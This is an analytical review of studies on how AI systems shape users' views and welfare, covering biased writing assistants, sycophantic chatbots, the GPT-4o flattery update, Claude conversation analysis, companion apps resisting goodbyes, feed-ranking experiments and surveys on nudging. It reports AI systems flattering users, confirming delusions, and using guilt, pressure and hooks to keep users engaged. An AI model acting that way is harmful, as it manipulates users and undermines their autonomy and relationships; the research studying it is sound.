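Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, studied a less obvious form of persuasion than debate. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer. Their posts leaned towards that answer, according to independent judges, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

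*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation based on how people write with such a tool. Writers begin to evaluate and elaborate on the assistant's suggestions instead of searching their memories for ideas. Someone who would have remembered how a group chat helped her through an illness may not recall it if the assistant has already suggested a sentence about teenage anxiety, and may instead develop that point in her own words.

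*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by a Cornell Tech team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, reports two experiments with 2,582 people on more divisive subjects. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty and voting rights for felons among those subjects, and quotes Naaman calling the effect "the subtlest of manipulations". Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased suggestions changed attitudes more than ready-made arguments did. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the change.

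The failed warnings are a problem for Strudler's test, which seems to imply that the assistant did not manipulate people if their views shifted even after a warning. One could reply that the warning was incomplete. People can know that a tool is biased without noticing, halfway through a sentence, that they have stopped looking for their own ideas. A fairer test would also explain how the tool influences them.

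Both experiments measured opinions shortly after the task. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about endorsement, although it studied how texts come across to readers, not whether the writers changed their minds. In the study, 2,939 people wrote political paragraphs with and without AI help. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were written with AI help judged the writers to be more opinionated and more competent when they had used it. The writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even when the researchers made them aware of them. When the researchers trained models to reduce the distortions that people objected to, users accepted the text less often.

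These writers would therefore answer differently if asked whether they endorsed the distortion than if asked whether they endorsed the paragraph. A developer who counted acceptances would conclude that people were happy with what the AI had done.

### Flattery over one conversation and over three weeks

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied chatbots that take the user's side in a quarrel. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering AI. Those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in a companion experiment that used written scenarios.

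These results are judgements and intentions recorded straight after the conversation, and nobody checked who eventually apologised. Participants rated the flattering AI's replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. These responses suggest that they approved of the AI, but someone who learned that it took everybody's side might value its verdict less.

In the written scenarios, the alternative to flattery was a reply that agreed with the popular verdict that the person was in the wrong, so the gap between the two groups may reflect the effect of criticism as well as flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) instead compared a flattering AI with a neutral one that presented several perspectives. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering version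 did not lead participants to blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

The same team ran one of the few longer trials. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI every other day, or used no AI. At the end, people with the flattering AI were almost as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people with the neutral AI. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), but spent no less time with other people.

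People care more about whom they confide in than about rail policy, and the shift in this preference appeared early and lasted throughout the three weeks. It was small, and it isn't clearly a distortion. The statistical analysis linked it to how understood people felt and how helpful they found the conversations, so some may have learned that the chatbot was good company. It is more troubling that the flattering AI also made friends seem worse by comparison. The drop in social satisfaction went with a narrowing gap between how understood people felt by the AI and by the humans around them.

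In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to. In the three-week trial, people felt better after talking to the flattering AI. Scoring an assistant on how people feel after each conversation would therefore reward flattery, while scoring it on how satisfied they are with their social lives would slightly penalise it.

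These experiments typically last three weeks, whereas Alice's assistant soothed her for a year. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some of its participants to talk to the companion chatbot Replika for three weeks, and reports that earlier trials ran for three to five weeks.

### From a moved rating to a changed value

The same rise in a participant's support for high-speed rail, from 40 to 75 on a slider, could have several causes. The AI may have told her something true about emissions or something false about costs. She may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, or she may have come to care more about the climate. Only the last is preference shaping in the narrow sense, and only some of these changes involve manipulation.

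In the DeepMind study, about seven in ten replies contained none of the cues even under explicit steering, so a participant who flipped may well have responded to an ordinary argument. We can learn even less about values from the health and finance tasks, because the supplements and funds were invented and participants had no long-held attachment to them.

If an effect lasts, it is less likely that participants changed their answers only out of politeness to the researchers. But a lasting effect doesn't show whether their values changed or only their beliefs, since someone who accepts a false figure about rail costs may go on believing it for years.

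Better designs could separate changes in belief from changes in values. Researchers could correct the AI's false claims after the conversation. If the rating then returned to 40, the AI had probably changed a belief. They could also ask about an issue that the conversation didn't cover but that involves the same value. For example, a participant who now cares more about the climate should also have become more supportive of taxing flights, whereas one who has only learned a fact about trains should not.

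Researchers could test endorsement by showing each participant the AI's instructions and her transcript, then asking whether she would keep her new opinion and whether she would have agreed to the conversation beforehand. This would apply Christman's test of autonomy to actual cases. It would work best for small changes like the ones in these experiments, because people would still judge the transcript by the standards they held before the conversation.

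## What is seen in deployed chatbots, companion apps and recommender systems

Records from deployed products show how systems behave when no researcher has set them a goal, but outsiders seldom know how a company trained its system.

A harmful pattern in a product could have at least three explanations. The company may have optimised the system for something that the pattern increases, such as time spent in the app. Users may have asked for it. Or the pattern may be a by-product of training for something else, as when a language model learns clinginess from the romantic fiction in its training data. These explanations can overlap. If people reward a chatbot for telling them what they asked to hear, and the company trains on those rewards, the first two explanations both apply. Only the first closely resembles what the argument about welfare optimisers describes.

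### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week by OpenAI's count. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

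OpenAI's update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those already used in training. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably made the shift towards flattery larger because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

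Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no test required for release measured flattery. OpenAI followed the users' reaction and released the model. It therefore relied too much on user approval both in training the model and in deciding to release it.

OpenAI then promised to test for flattery before each release, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when users' ratings look good, and to give hands-on testers more say. It also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in collecting and using feedback. That weighting should help with flattery that people tire of. Like the follow-up surveys Anderson and colleagues propose, it would do less about an assistant like Alice's, which leaves her satisfied in the long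 term.

Optimisation seems the best explanation here. OpenAI names the training signal and describes how it could have had this effect, and Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a chatbot on simulated ratings. However, the rollback undid all the changes at once, so it shows that the update caused the behaviour but not which change was responsible. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and doesn't say how often the model flattered people or how much the ratings contributed.

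### What Claude's users hand over

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Transcripts seldom reveal what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, that is, whether a conversation was of a kind that could easily lead to it. They looked separately for signs that it had happened, such as expressions of regret or actions based on a false belief.

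The table combines their figures with some from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Type of potential | What counts as severe | Severe cases | Moderate cases | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms delusions or supplies fabricated information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 | None found |
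| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions and actions, in several areas of life, to the AI | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 5,600 |

A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one graded the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95 per cent of its grades fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test, because a "moderate" grade counts as agreeing with a "severe" one, and moderate cases are several times more common. The rates of severe cases are therefore rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against reading them as precise.

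The rates also depend heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 of them would involve severe reality distortion at the overall rate.

In some of the worst cases, Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof that the user was under surveillance. In others, it declared a user's partner "toxic", or wrote complete romantic messages and told the user to wait three or four hours before sending them. Some people who had sent such messages later told Claude "it wasn't me".

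Most definitions of manipulation would not cover many of these conversations. Someone who asks Claude to judge all her quarrels falls into the value judgement category even if its judgements are wise. This is closer to giving up control than to having her preferences reshaped, although she can take the decisions back whenever she likes.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues classified about 500,000 more, which users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three types received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when there were signs that a user had actually made an inauthentic value judgement or acted against their values. The researchers did not ask the same people twice, so this doesn't show that users changed their minds. The signs often included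 expressions of regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising.

People who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still rated their conversations higher than average. Most indicated that they continued to hold those beliefs. A developer who looked only at ratings would count these conversations as successes.

Direct evidence shows that users ask for much of this. Nearly everyone in the value judgement category sought Claude's verdict, and few pushed back. Anthropic concludes that users "are not being passively manipulated". Still, training helps determine whether Claude gives a verdict or asks the user what she thinks. Sharma and colleagues tested one part of that training, a preference model that scores possible replies. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then selected the replies that the preference model scored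 highest. On these artificial prompts, the selection did little to raise or lower the share of disempowering replies. Training directly on users' thumbs-up ratings might well raise it.

Disempowerment was also more common when users showed signs of vulnerability. About one in 300 users showed severe signs. Training like that simulated by Williams and colleagues could produce this pattern, since their model learned to single out vulnerable users. But vulnerable people may instead ask for more direction, and we can't tell from the transcripts which explanation is right. Researchers could test this by sending a model the same request with and without signs of vulnerability.

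In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after the release of two new Claude models. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the new models were responsible, different people were leaving ratings, or the people leaving ratings had become more willing to discuss their problems.

### Companion apps that don't want to say goodbye

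Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and most earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times for each app, and two of them classified the replies to the goodbye by hand, with very high agreement.

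PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59 per cent of goodbyes, Talkie to 57 per cent, Replika to 31 per cent, Character.ai to 26.5 per cent and Chai to 13.5 per cent. The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies. The study's headline average of 37 per cent leaves out Flourish, and the average for all six apps is 31 per cent.

These rates are per goodbye, and many people leave without saying one. Only 11.5 per cent of real conversations from Flourish contained a farewell. The share was much higher in long conversations, so the tactic may reach the most devoted users most often.

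De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of such replies by having 1,161 people talk to a purpose-built chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and said whether they would consider quitting an app that behaved this way.

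| Reply to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average number of messages people sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | n/a | 0.23 | 46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
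| Describes physically holding the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because some replies combined several tactics.

All five replies kept people talking for longer. The most effective was the hint, in which the chatbot mentioned that it wanted to say one more thing. De Freitas and colleagues report that it produced up to 14 times more engagement, measured in messages, and that people stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of them. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely.

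The audit can't show why the apps behave like this. The companies have a motive, but some evidence suggests that they did not train their chatbots specifically to keep people from leaving. The hint worked best in the experiment and did not significantly increase people's intention to quit, so such training would probably have made it common. Yet only about one in six manipulative replies used it, while the most common tactic added less than one message. This evidence is fairly weak, because paid participants who are new to a chatbot may react differently from people who have talked to the same companion for months.

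User demand may also explain these tactics. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters, and on Character.ai users create characters. A character may be possessive because its creator wrote it that way and its fans like it. The result for Flourish shows that an app can avoid these tactics, but it doesn't show what causes them, because Flourish differs from the other apps in its purpose, its design and how it makes money.

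### Experiments on social media feeds

Feeds allow a better comparison, since researchers can change what some users see and leave everyone else's feed alone. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this without the platform's help in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and posts with at least four signs counted as hostile. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts down some users' feeds and added more of them to others' for a week. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

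Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended with ratings 2.1 points higher than the control group's, and those who saw more ended 2.5 points lower. Piccardi and colleagues compare each difference to about three years of change in these feelings in the United States. Changing the feeds also shifted anger and sadness by about four or five points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards.

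Large experiments during the 2020 US election found much less. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first, in place of the usual ranking. They spent substantially less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Experiments in the same collaboration with Meta that reduced reshared posts, or posts from like-minded sources, didn't change attitudes either, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

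One likely reason for the difference is that the chronological feed changed many things at once. It showed people more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook, and these changes may have offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they expected to matter.

It may also matter that the Meta participants had already been using a ranked feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave active American users of X either a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Some participants had been using each kind beforehand, so the experiment could test both switching the ranking on and switching it off. People who moved to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more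 likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Moving from the ranked feed to the chronological one had little effect.

The ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. An experiment that only switches ranking off could therefore find no effect even if ranking had shaped people's views years earlier. People's party identification did not detectably change in either direction. The University of St.Gallen suggests that party identification may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

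But prior exposure can't be the whole explanation. Piccardi and colleagues' participants had been using a ranked feed too, yet their feelings about opponents warmed within a week of seeing fewer hostile posts. The effects of a ranked feed may fade sooner from people's feelings about opponents than from the list of accounts they follow. The experiments also took place on different platforms and in different years, so they can't show how much each difference contributed.

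Moving hostile posts up or down in the feed had no significant effect on reposts, likes or time spent on X, and hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. These findings don't show that platforms have an incentive to make people hostile. But political posts as a whole drew more engagement than other posts, and about a third of the political posts people saw were hostile, so a feed that ranks posts by engagement could spread hostility as a by-product.

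Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed increased engagement. It may have done so by changing people's opinions, or just by showing them posts they already liked. Everitt and colleagues' test for a control incentive requires knowing how much people would have engaged with the ranked feed if their opinions had stayed the same, which these experiments didn't measure.

### From engagement to welfare

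None of these studies observed a system whose objective was people's welfare, so they bear on such a system only by analogy. In each product, a score such as ratings or time spent depends on how people respond, and the product can affect their responses in ways they might object to. The GPT-4o update shows that a developer can strengthen such an objective without noticing the consequences. The philosophical argument has the same structure, with a measure of welfare in place of the score. Whether a system optimising that measure would cause a particular kind of harm seen in these products depends on whether the harm would raise measured welfare.

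A system that maximised users' pleasure probably wouldn't use the hints given when they say goodbye, because the hints made people stay longer without enjoying it more. Most theories of welfare would also count the messages that Claude's users regretted sending as a loss.

The users who kept believing in conspiracies are closer to Alice, because they still approved of what had happened to them. A system that measured welfare by satisfaction might therefore steer people towards such beliefs. But some of these users had also lost money, friends or health, and a broader measure of welfare would include those losses.

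Piccardi and colleagues' experiment may be the closest parallel, though it isn't an example of harm. Participants felt less angry and sad without hostile posts, which would be a good reason to hide them in a feed that maximised welfare. Hiding them would also change how people felt about their political opponents. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, but about three quarters of them, including those in the control groups, noticed no effect on their experience of X. If a platform made the same change without telling anyone, the change could count as manipulation under Susser and colleagues' account, even if the platform had measured its users' welfare correctly.

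## What people say about being influenced

Several tests of legitimate influence depend on what people would accept. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off by their own judgement, Pettigrew wants people to approve both before and after, and a test in Anthropic's constitution is whether a user would consent if she understood what was happening. Applying such tests requires finding out what people think. *Behavioral Economics and Public Opinion*, which draws on surveys about nudges in 18 countries, calls this knowledge essential but says that people's answers can't settle the moral questions.

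### Unprompted wishes about AI

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyses answers from PRISM, an existing survey of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. The survey asked people to imagine instructing an AI language model how to behave. They described, in two to five sentences, the traits it should consistently show and anything they didn't want to see. A researcher then sorted the answers by the values they mentioned.

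Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent. Influence was the trait people most often rejected. About 18 per cent didn't want an AI that advances a position or tries to sway its users, and 1 per cent wanted one. Many of the objectors wanted the AI to leave decisions to them. Others worried about bias. Some complained of a Western slant and others of a "woke" one, and they blamed designers, companies, governments or religious bodies.

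The 18 per cent includes people who asked only for an unbiased AI, so it doesn't measure opposition to influence as such. Someone who dislikes biased training data may not mind an assistant that openly urges her to exercise. About four in five respondents didn't mention influence, but nobody asked them about it, so we can't count them as accepting it. Respondents spent a median of 13 minutes on a survey of about 20 questions, so their answers mostly show what was already on their minds. People who have never imagined a chatbot soothing them out of a worry won't think to forbid it. Sorting the answers also took some judgement, and a second researcher who independently sorted a tenth of them agreed with the first only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

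Some respondents asked for influence but described it in more favourable terms. One wanted AI to guide every human being "in a good way", and others wanted it to validate their feelings. One remarked that AI has no feelings but that false compassion would still "go a long way". The compassion wouldn't deceive that person, because they know it's false. On the hidden influence account, it wouldn't manipulate them either, however much it changed how they felt.

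### Approval of nudges

In surveys about nudges, people say directly whether they accept being influenced, though by governments rather than AI. *A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging?* (Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber, 2017) reports a late 2016 survey of about 1,000 people in each of eight countries: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, Russia, South Africa and South Korea. Respondents could only approve or disapprove of each of 15 hypothetical policies, and the questionnaire avoided the word "nudge".

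Majorities approved of most of the policies in nearly every country. Campaigns against childhood obesity and distracted driving had overwhelming support. People were less keen on defaults that took their money. In most of the countries, majorities rejected an automatic charity donation on tax returns and an automatic carbon charge on air tickets, even though people could opt out of both.

One of the policies would require cinemas to show subliminal messages against smoking and overeating, which flash by too quickly for viewers to notice. Sunstein and colleagues regard this as manipulation and expected people to reject it. In Canada, Japan and Russia, the results roughly matched earlier surveys, in which most people objected but a large minority approved. But majorities approved in Australia, Brazil, China and South Africa.

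The questionnaire also included a policy requiring cinemas to run open messages with the same purpose, and majorities in all eight countries approved of it. People in Canada, Japan and Russia therefore seem to have objected to the secrecy rather than the aim. Sunstein and colleagues suggest that people in the countries where majorities accepted the hidden messages may not find subliminal advertising especially troubling, or may think the goal important enough to excuse it.

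If the second explanation is right, public opinion may do little to restrain a benevolent AI. Earlier surveys found that people turn against a nudge when it conflicts with the interests or values of those it affects, or when it serves an illicit purpose such as religious favouritism. These objections are mostly to the nudge's aim, so many people might overlook the methods of an AI that pursued an aim they shared, such as improving their health. They might be less forgiving of a company's chatbot than of a health ministry, but these surveys didn't test that.

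High approval can be a product of influence. Approval of nudges was highest in China, where Sunstein and colleagues think people may trust the government, agree with its goals, or have adapted to a state that often intrudes on private decisions. Respondents may also have felt pressure to approve, despite a promise of anonymity. A single survey can't separate these explanations. *Trusting nudges*, a survey of five other samples, found that approval was correlated with trust, but South Koreans approved of nearly every nudge in 2016 while crowds were protesting against their president. Adaptation is the most worrying possibility for AI, because people who had lived with persuasive assistants for years might approve of them because they were used to being persuaded.

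### What people call manipulation

People can approve of a policy and still think it manipulative. Sunstein and colleagues conclude from earlier research that people object to manipulation but define it quite narrowly, with subliminal advertising and visual illusions that slow down drivers as the main examples. If so, many people might not call Alice's assistant manipulative, since it only talks to her. But the narrow definition may partly reflect the questions people were asked. In ordinary speech, people also call guilt trips manipulative, and there is little reason to ask about those in a survey on government policy.

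In *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs*, 961 participants of 46 nationalities each described an occasion when they suspected that someone had manipulated them outside their awareness. They then rated the experience, including how much awareness and free choice they had kept. Letting participants choose the examples avoids imposing the researchers' own concept of manipulation. However, it captures only cases that people came to suspect, so it leaves out the covert influence that worked best.

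### Entering and leaving the experience machine

Nozick expected people to refuse his experience machine because they care about more than how their lives feel. When Weijers put the case to 79 first-year students, 66 preferred reality (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 2013). But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the thought experiment, about a third of those who refused had disregarded part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might malfunction.

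The philosopher Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the story in a 2010 study. As The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard varied what people were told they would find outside the program. The table compares some of his results with those of Weijers and those in Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017).

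| Choice | Respondents | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Leave reality for the machine (Nozick's case) | 79 students | 16% |
| Leave the machine for a maximum-security prison | 24 students | 87% |
| Leave the machine for life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| Advise a stranger who has spent half his life in each and was far happier in the machine | About 80 students | 55% |
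| Advise the same stranger if he would be equally happy in either | 81 online workers | 10% |

In reversed versions of the experience machine case, people are told that they already live in the machine and can leave it for a real life in Monaco. If people cared only about living in reality, nearly everyone would have chosen to leave. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain much of the reluctance to enter the machine. Rowland replies that the reversed cases don't remove status quo bias, because they make the machine the status quo.

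Weijers designed the stranger's case to avoid favouring either side. The share choosing the machine was about 40 percentage points higher than in Nozick's case. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 16 points of the rise to removing distractions, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and another 12 to dividing the stranger's past equally between the machine and reality. Choosing for someone else may also reduce the influence of people's attachment to their own lives, but status quo bias probably isn't the whole explanation.

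People's answers also depend on what their family and friends have done. In a later survey, 42 per cent of 140 online workers said that they should accept a permanent place in a machine. Weijers told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own and would be out of contact, and 68 per cent of them said they should accept. An AI could therefore make someone more willing to enter a machine by connecting her family and friends first.

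Rowland's result is the most direct evidence that people value more than pleasure. When the two lives were equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality for the stranger. The encyclopedia article objects that Rowland didn't let people answer that the lives were equally good, as a hedonist would. But he also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A better objection is that choosing reality meant giving up no happiness. Even someone who thinks reality probably doesn't matter has a reason to choose it if nothing is lost. The result therefore suggests that people give contact with reality some weight, but doesn't show how much. About half of Weijers's students would have the stranger give it up for a much happier life, so many people seem to give it limited weight.

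An AI that maximised only pleasure would thus neglect something that most of these respondents care about. A hedonist can reply that people sometimes want things that do them no good. The answers also depend on the details of the story. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill, and the share of people who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent. This rise isn't purely an effect of wording, because the pill changes how people feel without replacing the world around them.

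The reversed cases are especially important for tests that rely on approval. If a system asked people before connecting them to an experience machine, most would probably refuse. If it connected them first and asked later, De Brigard's figures suggest that at least half might stay, even if they would be rich outside. Their approval would then be a product of the influence, as it is with some nudges. When De Brigard stressed how different life outside would be, 59 per cent of his students said they would stay. Basil Smith put a similar question to a more varied group in two countries, and 71 per cent said they would stay, so the result isn't peculiar to De Brigard's students. However, different people answered the original and reversed versions, so these surveys don't show that the same person would refuse to enter and then refuse to leave. The choice was also hypothetical for everyone surveyed.

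### Changes of mind without an AI

People also change their answers when nobody is trying to influence them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in decisions about kidney transplants. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as their time on the waiting list, the number of children who depended on them and any past violent crimes. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details rearranged so that people wouldn't recognise them. The five sessions took place over up to two weeks, and the results cover 404 people who completed at least three of them.

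On average, participants gave an answer other than their usual one 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less so when the features conflicted.

A study that asked people only once before and once after a conversation could find even more change than this. Suppose someone chooses at random, picking patient A 80 per cent of the time and patient B 20 per cent of the time. The chance that two of her answers differ is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 per cent. If everyone were like her, about a third of participants would seem to have changed their minds after talking to an AI that had no effect on them. For a pair with a 6 per cent rate, the figure would be 11 per cent. If a few people whose answers varied a lot accounted for most of the changes, the figures would be lower, but not below 20 and 6 per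 cent.

Many of these changes cancel out when researchers average over a group, since some people move towards A and others towards B. A randomly assigned control group, like those in the persuasion experiments, lets researchers account for the changes that don't cancel out. Showing that an AI changed a particular person is much harder. If Alice gives a different answer this month, that alone is weak evidence that her assistant influenced her.

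The kidney study gives only a rough estimate of this noise. The decisions were hypothetical, and the participants were not doctors. People may be more consistent about familiar matters in their own lives, but they may also change more over a year than over two weeks. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, about two thirds completed too few sessions to be included, and they may have been less careful than those who were included.

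Some of the changes also seem to have been systematic, since many participants came to rely more heavily on the feature they considered most important. They may have been getting tired or working out what they really thought. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should ignore changes caused by tiredness and learn from those that come from people working out their views, but that choices alone can't show which is which. They recommend also asking people for their reasons.

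Unstable answers are a problem for consent too. Suppose Alice's assistant needs her permission to stop mentioning her test results, and she has a one in five chance of saying yes on any given day. If it asks on five separate days and acts on the first yes, it will get permission about two times in three without having changed her preferences. If it needed a yes on both of two days chosen in advance, the chance would be 4 per cent.
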